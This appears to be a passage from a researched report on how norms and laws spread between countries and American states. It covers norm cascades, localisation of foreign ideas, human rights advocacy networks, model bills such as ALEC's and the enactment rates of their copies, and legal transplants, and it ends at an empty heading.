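Finnemore and Sikkink count 20 states that adopted women's suffrage in the 82 years between 1848, when the Seneca Falls women's rights convention met in the United States, and 1930. Another 48 or so adopted it in the following 20 years. Before 1930, no country did so without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but some did afterwards. Gilardi connects this research with emulation, and the late adopters seem to have acted largely because modern states were expected to let women vote.

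Campaigners who copy methods from a country that adopted a law late may underestimate what it takes to pass it early. Women in New Zealand, Australia and Finland, the first countries to give women the vote, had to win the argument on its merits. None of the three was a great power. Britain and the United States, where some of the best-known campaigners lived, followed ten to twenty years later.

Finnemore and Sikkink say a cascade starts at a tipping point, which a norm rarely reaches before about a third of all states have accepted it. A third was about 20 states in 1930. By May 1997 it was about 60, and that many supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines. That December, more than 120 governments signed a treaty banning them. It also matters which states accept a norm. Britain and France both produced landmines, so their support in mid-1997 counted for more than that of a country that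 had never made or used any. South Africa under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments through its moral standing. The ban spread even though the United States refused to sign.

These figures do not make one third a target. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will, and a norm could spread to a third of states and stop there. Galton's problem also applies, because a cascade can include coercion and independent decisions as well as imitation. Some of the states that gave women the vote between 1930 and 1950 were writing their first constitutions, and Japan introduced women's suffrage under American occupation.

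Many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage also organised a powerful campaign against alcohol, but it never reached a tipping point. Finland, Norway and the United States were among the countries that banned most alcoholic drinks and later repealed the bans. Finnemore and Sikkink think the campaigns fared differently because suffrage was a matter of legal equality, whereas drinkers seemed mostly to harm themselves. They add that norms against drinking and smoking may have grown stronger once people learned about harm to unborn children and the effects of second-hand smoke.

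This explanation is plausible, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because campaigners can often redescribe an issue. Temperance campaigners, for example, did talk about drunken husbands who beat their wives. Richard Price, whose work Finnemore and Sikkink discuss, argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons and that nothing special about them explains why governments prohibited them. It helped that people associated them with poison, which governments had already banned.

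Governments can also abandon a norm after its cascade. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. *Norms and Norm Contestation*, a later account of this research, criticises much of the early work for studying only how states affect norms or only how norms affect states. That approach makes it harder to explain why governments keep arguing about a norm they have already accepted.

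### Reworking a foreign idea

In the cascade model, governments mostly accept or resist a norm that others have written. Acharya (2004) objects in *How Ideas Spread* that this leaves out the part recipients play in shaping it. Acharya argues that foreign ideas usually take hold when local actors reshape them to fit existing beliefs and institutions, a process the paper calls localisation. The concept comes from historians of Southeast Asia, who describe how early rulers there borrowed the Hindu ideas of kingship that strengthened their authority and left out what did not suit them.

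Acharya tests the idea on two proposals to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members have a strict rule against interfering in one another's affairs. Around 1990 the Soviet Union, Canada and Australia each proposed a security organisation for Asia and the Pacific like the one European states had built to reduce Cold War tension. The European organisation had binding rules, inspections of military activity and a role in human rights. ASEAN governments disliked all of this, and they disliked outsiders telling them what to do.

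Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, then stopped citing Europe as the model and instead praised ASEAN's own record. A group of Southeast Asian research institutes took up the idea and presented it as a regional initiative. They kept the principle that rivals should talk in one forum, but dropped the inspections and the link to domestic politics. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with the United States, China and Russia as members. Its measures were voluntary, and it had no secretariat.

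The other proposal came from inside ASEAN. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed "flexible engagement", which would let members discuss one another's domestic problems if these affected the region. Western governments favoured such ideas, and the crisis had given members a reason to change. Yet ASEAN adopted only some weak measures, because the proposal would have relaxed the rule against interference and local supporters had little room to adapt it.

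ASEAN's leaders may have rejected flexible engagement simply because governments rarely want their neighbours to criticise them, whatever their traditions, and these leaders had a good deal to lose. Acharya's cases also concern a regional organisation, not laws that a parliament passes and police enforce. But the same pattern appears in two campaigns against domestic customs, which Acharya takes from Keck and Sikkink. Foreign opponents of foot-binding in China succeeded around 1900 because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve the position of women as part of strengthening the nation. In Kenya in the 1930s, campaigners against female circumcision failed because nationalists had made the practice a symbol of their own culture.

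Acharya draws several practical conclusions. A foreign proposal has better prospects if:

- respected local people promote it and do not look like agents of outsiders;
- it strengthens existing institutions instead of replacing them;
- they can attach it to a local rule or tradition;
- they can trim it without losing its core.

The last condition is the difficult one for anyone who hopes to copy a law's effect. Southeast Asian governments accepted the security forum after its supporters had removed inspections, which were a large part of the purpose in Europe. Local allies may have to make similar changes to get a copied law passed, and those changes may remove the part that made it work.

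Some imported policies need less reworking. Gilardi cites research by Kurt Weyland that distinguishes detailed models, such as the private pension system Chile introduced in the 1980s, from broad principles, such as universal health care. Governments tend to adopt a detailed model with few changes, whereas a principle leads to reforms that differ from one country to the next.

### Changes in law and changes in conduct

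Keck and Sikkink distinguish several kinds of influence. A network may get an issue discussed, change what governments say, change procedures, change policy, or change what governments do. A campaign can therefore win a treaty signature and change nothing else. Human rights are the best test of how often this happens, because researchers have scored governments every year for decades on killings, torture and political imprisonment.

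*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) compares these repression scores from 1976 to 1999 with each government's ratification of human rights treaties. Ratification generally did not lead to better treatment of citizens, and repression sometimes worsened afterwards. The researchers suggest that governments often ratify for show, since a treaty that nobody enforces does not force them to change. But governments treated people better where more citizens belonged to international non-governmental organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui conclude that treaties help indirectly, by giving activists a recognised standard to demand. The membership result is uncertain, because a government that represses people less will also let more of them join such groups.

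In *Shaming and Blaming*, Murdie and Davis (2012) came closer to testing the boomerang. They used news reports to record when more than 400 human rights organisations publicly criticised governments between 1992 and 2004. Governments that were criticised improved their human rights practices only where human rights organisations were also present in the country or where other governments and bodies also criticised the government.

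*Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton's study of 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, found that many governments reduced some violations after public criticism but continued or increased others. For example, a government might hold elections but use more violence against its opponents.

These scores can make the networks look less effective than they are. Researchers base the scores largely on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which rely on local activists for information. A stronger network uncovers more abuse, so a country can appear to get worse because people are watching it more closely.

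### Which campaigns researchers and networks choose

Researchers who study individual campaigns tend to reach more hopeful conclusions than those who use statistics. *Seeing Double*, a 2009 review by Emilie Hafner-Burton and James Ron, examines this split in research on human rights. Case histories have usually covered well-known campaigns, and campaigns often become well known because they succeeded. The same bias affects studies of widely adopted state laws. Keck and Sikkink reduce the problem by pairing successes with failures, as does Acharya, but even their failures were prominent enough for historians to record.

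Advocacy networks also choose which causes to support. Clifford Bob argues in *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) that local movements compete for the attention of a few large foreign organisations, and that the neediest often lose. The Ogoni people of Nigeria's oil-producing delta found little foreign support when they complained of political exclusion, but won a worldwide following in the 1990s after they stressed pollution by the oil company Shell. Neighbouring peoples with similar grievances received much less attention.

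Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) tested for this kind of selection by counting Amnesty International's reports and press releases on 148 countries from 1986 to 2000. Amnesty published more about countries where abuses were worse, but also about countries that were powerful, received American military aid, were already covered by the news media or had been the subject of earlier Amnesty publications. Ron and colleagues point out that Keck and Sikkink agree with Bob about the cause. Money, media interest and public sympathy are limited, so organisations have to concentrate their effort where it will have most effect. Keck and Sikkink differ from Bob over how much harm this does.

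Charli Carpenter, in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), puts more weight on a handful of organisations at the centre of each network, which others wait for before taking up an issue. A small committee of scientists and philosophers began to campaign against autonomous weapons in 2009 but made limited headway with the large humanitarian organisations. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and an international coalition followed within months, although the dangers of the weapons had hardly changed. For an advocate with a new cause, the support of one central organisation may therefore matter more than that of many small ones.

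### Rival networks and restrictions on foreign funding

Opponents of a law can build cross-border networks too. In *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012), Bob shows how groups that oppose gun control and gay rights exchange arguments, money and advice across borders much as their adversaries do. Brazil held a referendum in October 2005 on banning the sale of guns and ammunition to civilians. Foreign gun-control groups supported the ban, and polls a few months earlier had shown a large majority for it. The American National Rifle Association had advised the ban's Brazilian opponents, who argued that the government was taking away a right. About 64 per cent of voters rejected the ban. Rising crime and distrust of the police may well have mattered more than American advice, but the campaign shows that opponents can share methods across borders as easily as advocates can.

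Governments can respond more bluntly by stopping local groups from receiving foreign money. Heiss and Johnson (2016) count such legal restrictions among the conditions that limit what international organisations can do in a country. In 2009 Ethiopia banned human rights work by groups that received more than a tenth of their income from abroad. Few Ethiopians could afford to fund such work, so the law weakened the local groups on which the boomerang depends. Ethiopia relaxed the law in 2019.

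Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2016), in *Hands Off My Regime!*, found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted laws restricting foreign funds for nongovernmental organizations between 1993 and 2012. Governments that received more foreign aid were more likely to adopt one, especially after a closely fought election, when leaders had reason to see foreign-funded groups as allies of the opposition. More countries have since passed laws on foreign-funded groups, including Hungary in 2017 and Kyrgyzstan and Georgia in 2024. The European Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's law in 2020.

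These restrictions spread partly by copying. Glasius, Schalk and De Lange (2020), in *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, followed 96 countries from 1992 to 2016 to test whether governments were reacting to protests in neighbouring countries that they feared would spread to their own, or imitating their neighbours' laws. The data gave little support to the first explanation and consistent support to the second. The researchers also compared the texts of laws from Africa and the Middle East and found provisions that one government had taken almost word for word from another.

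In 2025 Georgia's ruling party passed what it described as a translation of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. American prosecutors have seldom used that act against ordinary charities with foreign grants, but Georgian charities expected their government to use the same wording against them.

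## Model bills: what happens when the text itself is copied

A model bill is a ready-made legal text that its authors want many legislatures to pass. They look for legislators to introduce it, whereas Georgia's government itself sought out an American statute to translate. Copying the wording saves a legislator weeks of drafting. Evidence from the American states suggests that model bills mainly make it easier for advocates to put a proposal before many legislatures. Once introduced, copies pass about as often as other bills. They may work slightly less well than laws that legislators adapt, even though copying may seem the safest way to reproduce whatever made the original work.

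### Who writes model bills

Many model bills come from business and ideological groups. The best known is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973 to bring companies and state legislators together. According to Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, ALEC reported about 2,000 legislators as members, roughly a third of all state legislators. Most were Republicans. Legislators paid $50 a year, and companies paid $7,000 to $25,000. The State Innovation Exchange does similar work for liberals. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative research group in Arizona, writes bills for its home state and then considers whether other states might want them.

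Uniform laws come from the Uniform Law Commission, a public body founded in 1892 and made up mostly of lawyers, judges and legislators appointed by the states. It drafts laws on matters where differences between states cause trouble, such as sales, loans and wills. Every state has enacted at least most of its best-known product, the Uniform Commercial Code. Much of a uniform law's benefit comes from states having the same rules, since a bank that lends in twenty states would rather follow one set. A limit on asbestos lawsuits, by contrast, helps insurers in each state that passes it, whatever the others do.

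International bodies write model laws for countries to adopt. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written several on commercial subjects. Unlike a treaty, a model law is not binding, and each parliament can change the text as it likes.

### From draft to statute

At ALEC, committees of legislators and companies draft the bills. Bills they approve go to ALEC's board and then to members across the country. The companies have a good deal of control over the process. Hertel-Fernandez cites a *New York Times* report, based on meeting minutes, that corporate members sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted. ALEC's own policy director said that outside sources, including companies and their lawyers, wrote most of the bills.

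The bill then needs a sponsor in each state. Some legislators find model bills at conferences. Tommy Thompson, later governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings to "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'" Lobbyists approach other legislators. Joe Haveman, a state senator, sponsored a bill to protect the packaging company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims, though the company was not based in Michigan, his state. "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it," Haveman told reporters from USA Today, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, who published a joint investigation of model bills in 2019.

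Legislative staff usually turn the sponsor's idea into a formal bill, but they may change very little. In 2017 the office of Wisconsin's Assembly speaker sent the drafting staff the Goldwater Institute's bill on free speech at universities and asked for it to be "drafted as stated". Other members can then sign on to a bill without reading it. In Pennsylvania they decide from a short memo, which need not mention who wrote the bill. Thomas Murt, a Republican member there, was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator in the country. Thirteen of them became law.

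Most bills die in committee. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) covers more than a million state bills and finds that, averaged across states, 41 per cent reached a vote or debate in the full chamber. The share was below 15 per cent in New Jersey and Massachusetts and about 75 per cent in Colorado and Arkansas. Supporters of a model bill often send the same expert witness to one committee after another. Mark Behrens, a lawyer and co-chair of ALEC's civil justice committee, testified in at least 13 states for a bill on asbestos claims. The Colorado senator who called him as a witness later said he had not known that Behrens also worked for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby.

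The bill must still pass each chamber and go to the governor for a decision, and legislators can remove or rewrite any part of it along the way.

### The 2019 count

The journalists in the 2019 investigation collected more than 2,100 model bills and used a program to compare them with nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the program compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns". If they also shared a string of six words, it gave the pair a score of up to 100, based on the longest passage they had in common and the number of shorter ones.

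The journalists counted only bills that scored 80 or more, which meant that legislators had copied a substantial amount of text. They found about 10,000, of which more than 2,100 became law. Another 10,000 or so scored below 80 but were probably copies too. The program could not detect ideas that legislators had borrowed and reworded, or copies of models that had been kept private, so the true number of copies was higher.

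The journalists also sorted the copies by the kind of group that wrote the model. *Lawmakers put their names on copycat bills* (Corbin, 2023) gives the number introduced for each kind, and *Industry and conservative special interest groups run wild in Virginia* (Vakil, 2019) gives the number enacted. Dividing the number enacted by the number introduced gives the enactment rate.

| Who wrote the model | Copies introduced | Copies enacted | Share enacted |
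|---|---|---|---|
| Industry groups | 4,301 | 1,151 | 27% |
| Conservative groups | 4,012 | 811 | 20% |
| Liberal groups | 1,602 | 142 | 9% |
| All, including 248 others | 10,163 | more than 2,100 | about 21% |

The figures are consistent, with introduced copies totaling 10,163 and enacted copies from the three main groups totaling 2,104. The distinction between industry and conservative groups is less clear, because conservative groups also push bills that benefit industry and the journalists had to give each bill a single label.

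### Is 21 per cent a high rate?

This depends on how often ordinary bills pass, and published figures vary widely. LexisNexis' *Why State Legislative Passage Rates Vary* (2020) puts the average at about 20 per cent over each two-year period. Eidelman and colleagues put it above 30 per cent. Quorum's *State Legislatures Are More Productive Than Congress* (2016) gives 19.3 per cent for state senate bills and 13.3 per cent for state house bills, while a February 2026 Quorum update gives almost 26 per cent for the past decade.

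Part of the disagreement comes from how passage rates are averaged. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026) counts 436 laws from 626 bills in Colorado and, by mid-August, 280 laws from 9,742 bills in New Jersey. The average of the two states' rates is 36 per cent, but only 7 per cent of their combined bills had become law, because nearly all the bills were in New Jersey.

The 2019 count pools bills from every state, so it should be compared with a pooled passage rate. Van Erven's figures, pooled across all the states and Washington, DC, give a rate of about 16 per cent, with several legislatures still sitting. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015), in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, compared nearly 1,000 leaked business proposals with all state bills from 1995 to 2013. They traced 10,370 introduced bills (0.8 per cent of all those introduced) and 1,573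 enacted bills (0.7 per cent of all those enacted) to the proposals. These figures provide a second estimate of the pooled rate, implying that 15 to 20 per cent of all bills passed, allowing for rounding.

The copies in the 2019 count therefore passed at about the ordinary rate or slightly more often. Of the bills that Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin traced to business proposals, 15 per cent passed, which was no better than average. By ALEC's own count for 2009, 115 of 826 bills introduced were enacted, or 14 per cent.

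Industry's bills passed 27 per cent of the time and liberal groups' bills 9 per cent, but this doesn't show that industry's bills were three times as persuasive. LexisNexis reports that Utah and Idaho pass over 60 per cent of bills, and Minnesota and Missouri under 5 per cent. If liberal groups found more of their sponsors in states that pass few bills, their rate would be low however good the bills were. Republican control of most state legislatures for most of the period may also have lowered it. Hertel-Fernandez argues that conservative groups invest in lasting relationships with legislators as soon as those legislators are elected, and that liberal groups have not. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare copied bills with other bills in the same legislature in the same year.

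Counting bills also misses laws that pass by another route. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* notes that Congress often places the substance of one bill inside another that must pass, such as the annual defence bill. Wisconsin's copy of the campus speech bill failed, but the state's university system wrote the bill's ideas into new rules.

### Which legislatures copy

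Hertel-Fernandez tested whether legislators use ALEC's bills because they lack the time and staff to write their own. An internal document from the group listed 231 enactments of ALEC's bills in 1995. Virginia had 21, and the median state had three. Hertel-Fernandez combined this list with a survey from the same year that asked state legislators how they divided their time between policy work, such as studying legislation, and other work, such as campaigning.

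The statistical model predicted 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two in the state whose legislators spent the most. It predicted eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. In the most conservative state, having the least professional legislature instead of the most professional one added 11 ALEC laws. In the most liberal state it added three, a difference small enough to be chance. ALEC seems to have helped legislators who already agreed with it but lacked the means to act. In the ten states for which Hertel-Fernandez had records, junior legislators were also more likely to sponsor its bills.

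These results come from 49 states in a single year, and the predictions compare states at the extremes. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) covers a longer period and a wider range of laws, with nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. Six of the policies had a model bill. The study measured how closely each state's law matched the most similar earlier one.

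Hansen and colleagues used cosine similarity, a technique for detecting plagiarism that compares how often each word appears. Suppose one bill uses "infant" three times and "hospital" four times, and another uses "infant" four times and "hospital" three times. Multiplying the counts for each word and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each bill's counts can also be drawn as an arrow on a graph, with a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing 24 by the product of the two lengths, 25, gives a score of 0.96. Scores range from 0 for bills with no words in common to 1 for bills with identical counts. Hansen and colleagues multiplied the scores by 100, and the typical law in their data scored about 65.

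Less professional legislatures, which sit for fewer days and have less money for staff and salaries, copied more. On one standard index of professionalism, a law in New Hampshire, the least professional legislature, would score about 21 points higher for copying than the same law in California, the most professional. On another index, the gap was 14 points. Laws for which a model bill existed scored about nine points higher. Staff budgets seemed to be the most important part of professionalism, but that result did not hold under a more cautious statistical method.

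States were also more likely to adopt a policy that had a model bill. This is compatible with copied bills passing at ordinary rates, because an advocate can introduce a model bill in thirty states and try again each year, and some copies will pass even if each has only an average chance. All 12 policies had spread successfully, so the study provides little evidence about model bills that failed everywhere.

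Garrett and Jansa, writing for the LSE (2015), compared the wording of state laws with earlier laws and interest groups' model bills. On the two issues they studied, legislators tended to start from the interest group's model rather than from another state's law. If that is common, a series of similar laws may not mean that states are learning from each other's results.

Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, repeated the analysis with 18 policies. Legislatures with few resources copied more on average, but they rewrote complex policies at about the same rate as well-resourced legislatures. Staff shortages may therefore increase copying most for simple bills.

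### Where model bills stall

The asbestos bill that Behrens promoted, which ALEC called the Asbestos Transparency Act, stalled in Colorado when legislators examined it. It required people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to seek money from compensation trusts before they could sue a company. That process can take up to a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. At a 2017 hearing, a Democratic legislator called the bill "a gift to defendants" and voted against it. Colorado rejected it that year and again in 2018, and its sponsor gave up. Legislators in at least 32 states introduced the bill, and 12 states passed it.

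Another model bill failed when the people it would affect noticed it. The Goldwater Institute and ALEC promoted a bill to stop cities and counties from creating their own licensing requirements for jobs. Goldwater dropped similar bills after a public outcry. Its chief executive, Victor Riches, said that trying to abolish licences brought "people out of the woodwork". Many model bills use preemption, which stops lower levels of government from making rules. The tobacco industry used it against local smoking bans, and restaurant owners worked with ALEC on a bill against local sick-leave laws.

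Goldwater then wrote a different bill, which let people sue for damages if licensing rules had harmed them. Arizona passed it, but Riches acknowledged that nobody had used it.

Voters can also reject a model that legislators have passed. In 2011 Arizona began offering disabled children public money for private schooling, under a law that used language from Goldwater, ALEC and a school-choice group. Legislators later extended the scheme to all pupils, but voters overturned the extension in 2018 by 65 to 35 per cent. The legislature extended it to all pupils again in 2022, and opponents failed to force another vote.

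Model laws drafted in public can also fail. In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission completed a uniform law on software licences and other computer contracts. Consumer groups, libraries and many state attorneys general argued that it favoured software sellers. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia passed laws to protect their residents from it, and the commission stopped promoting it in 2003. The commission's expertise and official standing did not overcome opposition from organised groups that expected to lose under the law.

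Goldwater's most successful model bill had few opponents and perhaps little effect. Its "Right to Try" bill let terminally ill patients take experimental drugs that regulators had not approved. A consultant to a chain of cancer hospitals thought of the name, and focus groups liked it. Goldwater wanted enough states to pass the bill that Congress would feel obliged to follow, and Congress followed in 2018, after 41 states had passed it. But the federal drug regulator already let about 1,000 such patients a year take unapproved drugs, and granted more than 90 per cent of requests. The journalists could find only two patients who had used the new laws, apart from 200 in a trial run by one Texas doctor. The bill probably passed easily in part because it changed little.

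### The arbitration law

Among international model laws, UNCITRAL's text on commercial arbitration has spread especially widely. In arbitration, two companies in a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it, and courts enforce the decision. The model law sets out when national courts should help or stay out, and on what grounds they may overturn the decision. UNCITRAL adopted it on 21 June 1985. According to the law firm Gilbertson Davis, British Columbia was the first jurisdiction to enact it, and Canada the first country, in 1986.

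UNCITRAL's *Status* (2020) listed legislation based on the model law in 84 states and 117 jurisdictions. UNCITRAL now lists 93 states and 127 jurisdictions, but some of the increase may come from its wider description, which now covers legislation "based on or influenced by" the model. The number of jurisdictions also overstates the number of independent decisions. UNCITRAL counts Australia's states and territories separately, although their governments had agreed on a common text before they passed their laws between 2010 and 2017.

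Several features of the law probably explain its success, though their effects are hard to test. It is technical, and few voters have views on how to appoint an arbitrator. It has no obvious losers, whereas the asbestos bill's losers included dying patients. UNCITRAL's member governments, which have very different legal systems, negotiated the text before anyone had to enact it, and so dealt with many objections early. The law also comes with an explanatory note for the officials who draft the national version and the judges who will apply it (International Trade Centre, *UNCITRAL Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration*).

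Adopting the model also makes a country's rules familiar to foreign companies, which may bring it trade and arbitration business. Competition for that business would then be part of the explanation. England, France and Switzerland already hosted much of the world's arbitration and kept their own laws, while Singapore and Hong Kong, which wanted more of it, adopted the model.

Most campaigners cannot count on these conditions. A safety law imposes costs on an industry, which will read the text closely. The arbitration law's record is therefore better evidence for model laws that help businesses deal with each other than for model laws that restrict businesses.

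### Whether the copy keeps its working parts

A similarity score cannot confirm that a copied law has kept the important provisions of the original, because it weights all words equally. If legislators cut the one sentence that sets the fine in a 5,000-word bill, the score would barely fall, but the law might no longer deter anyone. Penalties, funding and the right to sue are often the provisions that opponents try hardest to remove.

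Small changes to a copied text can also add a lot to the law. Florida's 2005 "stand your ground" law protected people who used deadly force in self-defence. Oklahoma's 2011 version scored 88 out of 100 for similarity to it, but extended the protection to people at work. Indiana's law letting parents leave newborn babies safely with the authorities scored 71 against the Texas law, but changed the age limit and added protection for the identity of the person who left the baby. To know whether a copy has kept the provisions that make the law work, someone has to decide which provisions those are and compare them one by one.

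Copying everything is also risky, because some parts need to change. Missouri legislators once copied an ALEC model that cited the wrong federal statute, and Governor Jay Nixon vetoed the bill over the error. Indiana's 2015 religious freedom law combined two provisions that other states had passed separately. South Carolina's provision treated corporations as people, and Texas's let people use religious freedom as a defence in cases that did not involve the government. Together they seemed to allow businesses to discriminate against gay customers, and Indiana had to amend the law soon after passing it.

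Exact copying can be a considered choice. States may keep the wording of a uniform law because companies and courts benefit when it is the same everywhere, and New York took much of the wording of California's frontier AI law partly for that reason. Hansen and colleagues found that states copied more closely the later they adopted a policy. This could be because early adopters tried different versions and the rest settled on one, or because later legislatures paid less attention. One way to tell is to look at details that should differ, such as the names of agencies and references to other statutes. A legislature probably read the bill if it changed these details and kept the rest, and probably did not if it left them alone, as Missouri did and as Venezuela did with Mexico's tax blacklist.

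Route Fifty (2022) reports that Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell tested whether copying affects results. They measured how much of each state's laws on school bullying, youth vaping and organ donation came from other states, and compared this with surveys of young people and donor registrations. Laws with more copied text achieved about 12 per cent less than laws that states had customised, though a copied law still did better than no law.

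Jansa suggested that legislators who write their own version have to consult the people who will carry it out, who then understand the law better and want it to work. But the states that copy most also tend to have the smallest legislative staffs, and may run their programmes less well however their laws are worded. The 12 per cent could therefore partly reflect weaker governments.

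## Does a copied law have the same effect in its new place?

A law may be less effective when copied, even from one American state to another, and a law copied from another country also has to work with different courts, police and habits. Legislatures usually reproduce a foreign law's wording more fully than its effect. Copied laws seem to work best where people already understood the foreign law or adapted it to local conditions.

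### Watson and Legrand on legal transplants

Legal scholars call a law that one country takes from another a legal transplant. In *Legal Transplants*, the legal historian Watson (1974) disputed the common view that a society's laws grow out of its own way of life, pointing to how much law is borrowed. For example, one set of rules on married couples' property passed from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and from there to other western states. Watson thought that moving a rule was socially easy, and that lawyers could draft one basic code of private law for the whole Western world without great difficulty.

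Pierre Legrand, a law professor in Paris, denied that legal transplants happen at all. In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), he argued that a rule consists of words and the meaning that lawyers and judges give them, which they draw from their own language, education and traditions. Lawyers in the borrowing country give the words their own meaning, so they end up with a different rule. He concluded that, at best, only "a meaningless form of words" can move from one country to another.

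Legrand's example is a 1982 ruling by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that people with public law claims against the authorities had to use a special procedure instead of an ordinary lawsuit. French lawyers had long separated public from private law cases, but they did so in a system where judges lead the inquiry and some specialise in administration. England had no such system, and the ruling led to wide debate about which cases counted as public.

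Watson and Legrand would accept different evidence that a law has been transplanted. Watson requires only texts and history showing that one legal system took rules, concepts or structures from another. Legrand would want evidence that the words kept their original meaning in the new system, and doubts that they ever can. Watson replied that nobody supposes a borrowed rule works exactly as it did at home, and that he and Legrand were largely using "transplant" in different senses.

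Neither kind of evidence shows whether a copied law will have the same effect in its new place. A government can borrow a text, as Watson describes, and never apply it. Officials in two countries can also understand a rule differently yet get the same result from it. British and Australian judges may have different ideas of liberty, but a seat belt restrains a driver in both countries. Legrand's point probably matters more for laws that depend on judgement, such as a duty to take "reasonable" care, because local officials have to decide what the words require.

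### How 49 countries received foreign law

In the 1990s a group of economists argued that countries with law from the English tradition protected investors better than those with law from the French one. Some readers concluded that poor countries should copy laws from the right legal family. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard tested whether the way a country received foreign law mattered more than which family it came from.

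Berkowitz and colleagues studied 49 non-socialist countries. Ten, including England, France and the United States, had developed their formal law largely by themselves. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. The researchers classed 28 of these as unreceptive and 11 as receptive, because those 11 had adapted the foreign law or their people already knew its principles. Japan, for example, studied several foreign systems, moved from French drafts to a German model and left room for local custom. In Australia, settlers brought English law with them.

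To measure how well law worked, the researchers combined five survey scores from 1980 to 1995 into one weighted index, which they called legality. The scores, each from 0 to 10, covered the courts' efficiency, the rule of law, freedom from corruption, and the safety of contracts and of property from the government.

After allowing for legal family and OECD membership, the study found that unreceptive countries scored about three points lower on the legality index, equivalent to a fall of about 1.4 in each of its five component scores. Receptive countries did as well as those that had developed their own law. French law lowered the index by about two points. Unreceptive transfer lowered legality by 70 per cent of a standard deviation and French law by 48 per cent. With different scores from 1997 and 1998, these effects were 87 and 35 per cent.

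Berkowitz and colleagues also estimated that better legality was associated with higher income. Their model implies that Colombia, with an income of $1,400 a head in 1994, would have had about $3,785 if it had received its law well. That is a lot to conclude from 49 countries that were not randomly assigned to receive law well or badly. Meiji Japan's government was able to organise years of legal research and might have run good courts under any code. Australia's settlers brought capital and trading links as well as English law. The researchers acknowledge that they have no data on how well each country's earlier legal order worked.

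It is also hard to separate reception from wealth. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD by 1994, compared with 18 of the other 21. Classifying the countries required judgement too. Mexico copied a Spanish commercial code in 1854 but drew on several sources for a civil code twenty years later, so the researchers checked that their results held when they counted it as half receptive. Another difficulty with such studies, according to the legal scholar Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, is that many legal systems do not belong neatly to one family.

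The study's main limit for someone copying a single law is that it compares whole legal systems a century after they arrived. It gives a reason to expect adapted laws to work better, but cannot predict how any one of them will do.

### Uninformed, incomplete and inappropriate transfer

The political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh described three ways a government can copy a policy and fail. Henderson's *Theorizing Negative Cases of Policy Transfer and Diffusion through Policy Learning* lists all three among the reasons a policy may disappoint even after a government has adopted it easily.

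In uninformed transfer, the copier knows too little about how the policy works in the place it came from. Colombia's adoption of the Spanish commercial code of 1829 fits this description. According to Berkowitz and colleagues, legislators copied it almost blindly but dropped the requirement for state approval of new corporations, which most of Europe still had. The legislative records contain no explanation for the omission. When Colombia amended the code at the end of the century, it followed Chile's model and made approval compulsory. By then, most other countries had relaxed the rule.

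A transfer is incomplete when the copier leaves out parts that made the policy work. When Italy drew on American law to reform its criminal justice system in the 1980s, it left out several crucial parts, according to Graziadei's *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*. Plea bargaining was probably one of them. American courts have time for long trials, with lawyers questioning each witness, because most defendants plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence. Italy's new code at first allowed such deals only for minor sentences, and the constitution obliges prosecutors to pursue every case, so far more cases went to trial.

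A transfer is inappropriate when the copier pays too little attention to differences between the two societies. In 1926, Turkey enacted a civil code based on Switzerland's, replacing Islamic family law with secular rules that most of the population resisted. Many couples kept marrying only in religious ceremonies, and parliament repeatedly had to pass laws to make their children legitimate. But Kemal Atatürk's government had chosen the Swiss code partly because it did not fit Turkish society, which the government wanted to change. Turkey kept the code and later amended it to give women more equal rights, so the transfer might have looked like a failure in 1936 but not in 2006.

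These labels work better as warnings than as explanations. A critic can almost always call a failed copy incomplete, because it must have lacked something the original had. Some copies also fail for domestic reasons. Britain's Child Support Agency began collecting maintenance from absent parents in 1993. It drew on American practice and soon ran into trouble. In *The British Child Support Agency*, Dolowitz (2001) asked whether its American origins were to blame, but an agency can also fail because ministers rush it or managers run it badly.

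### Governments that looked and did not copy

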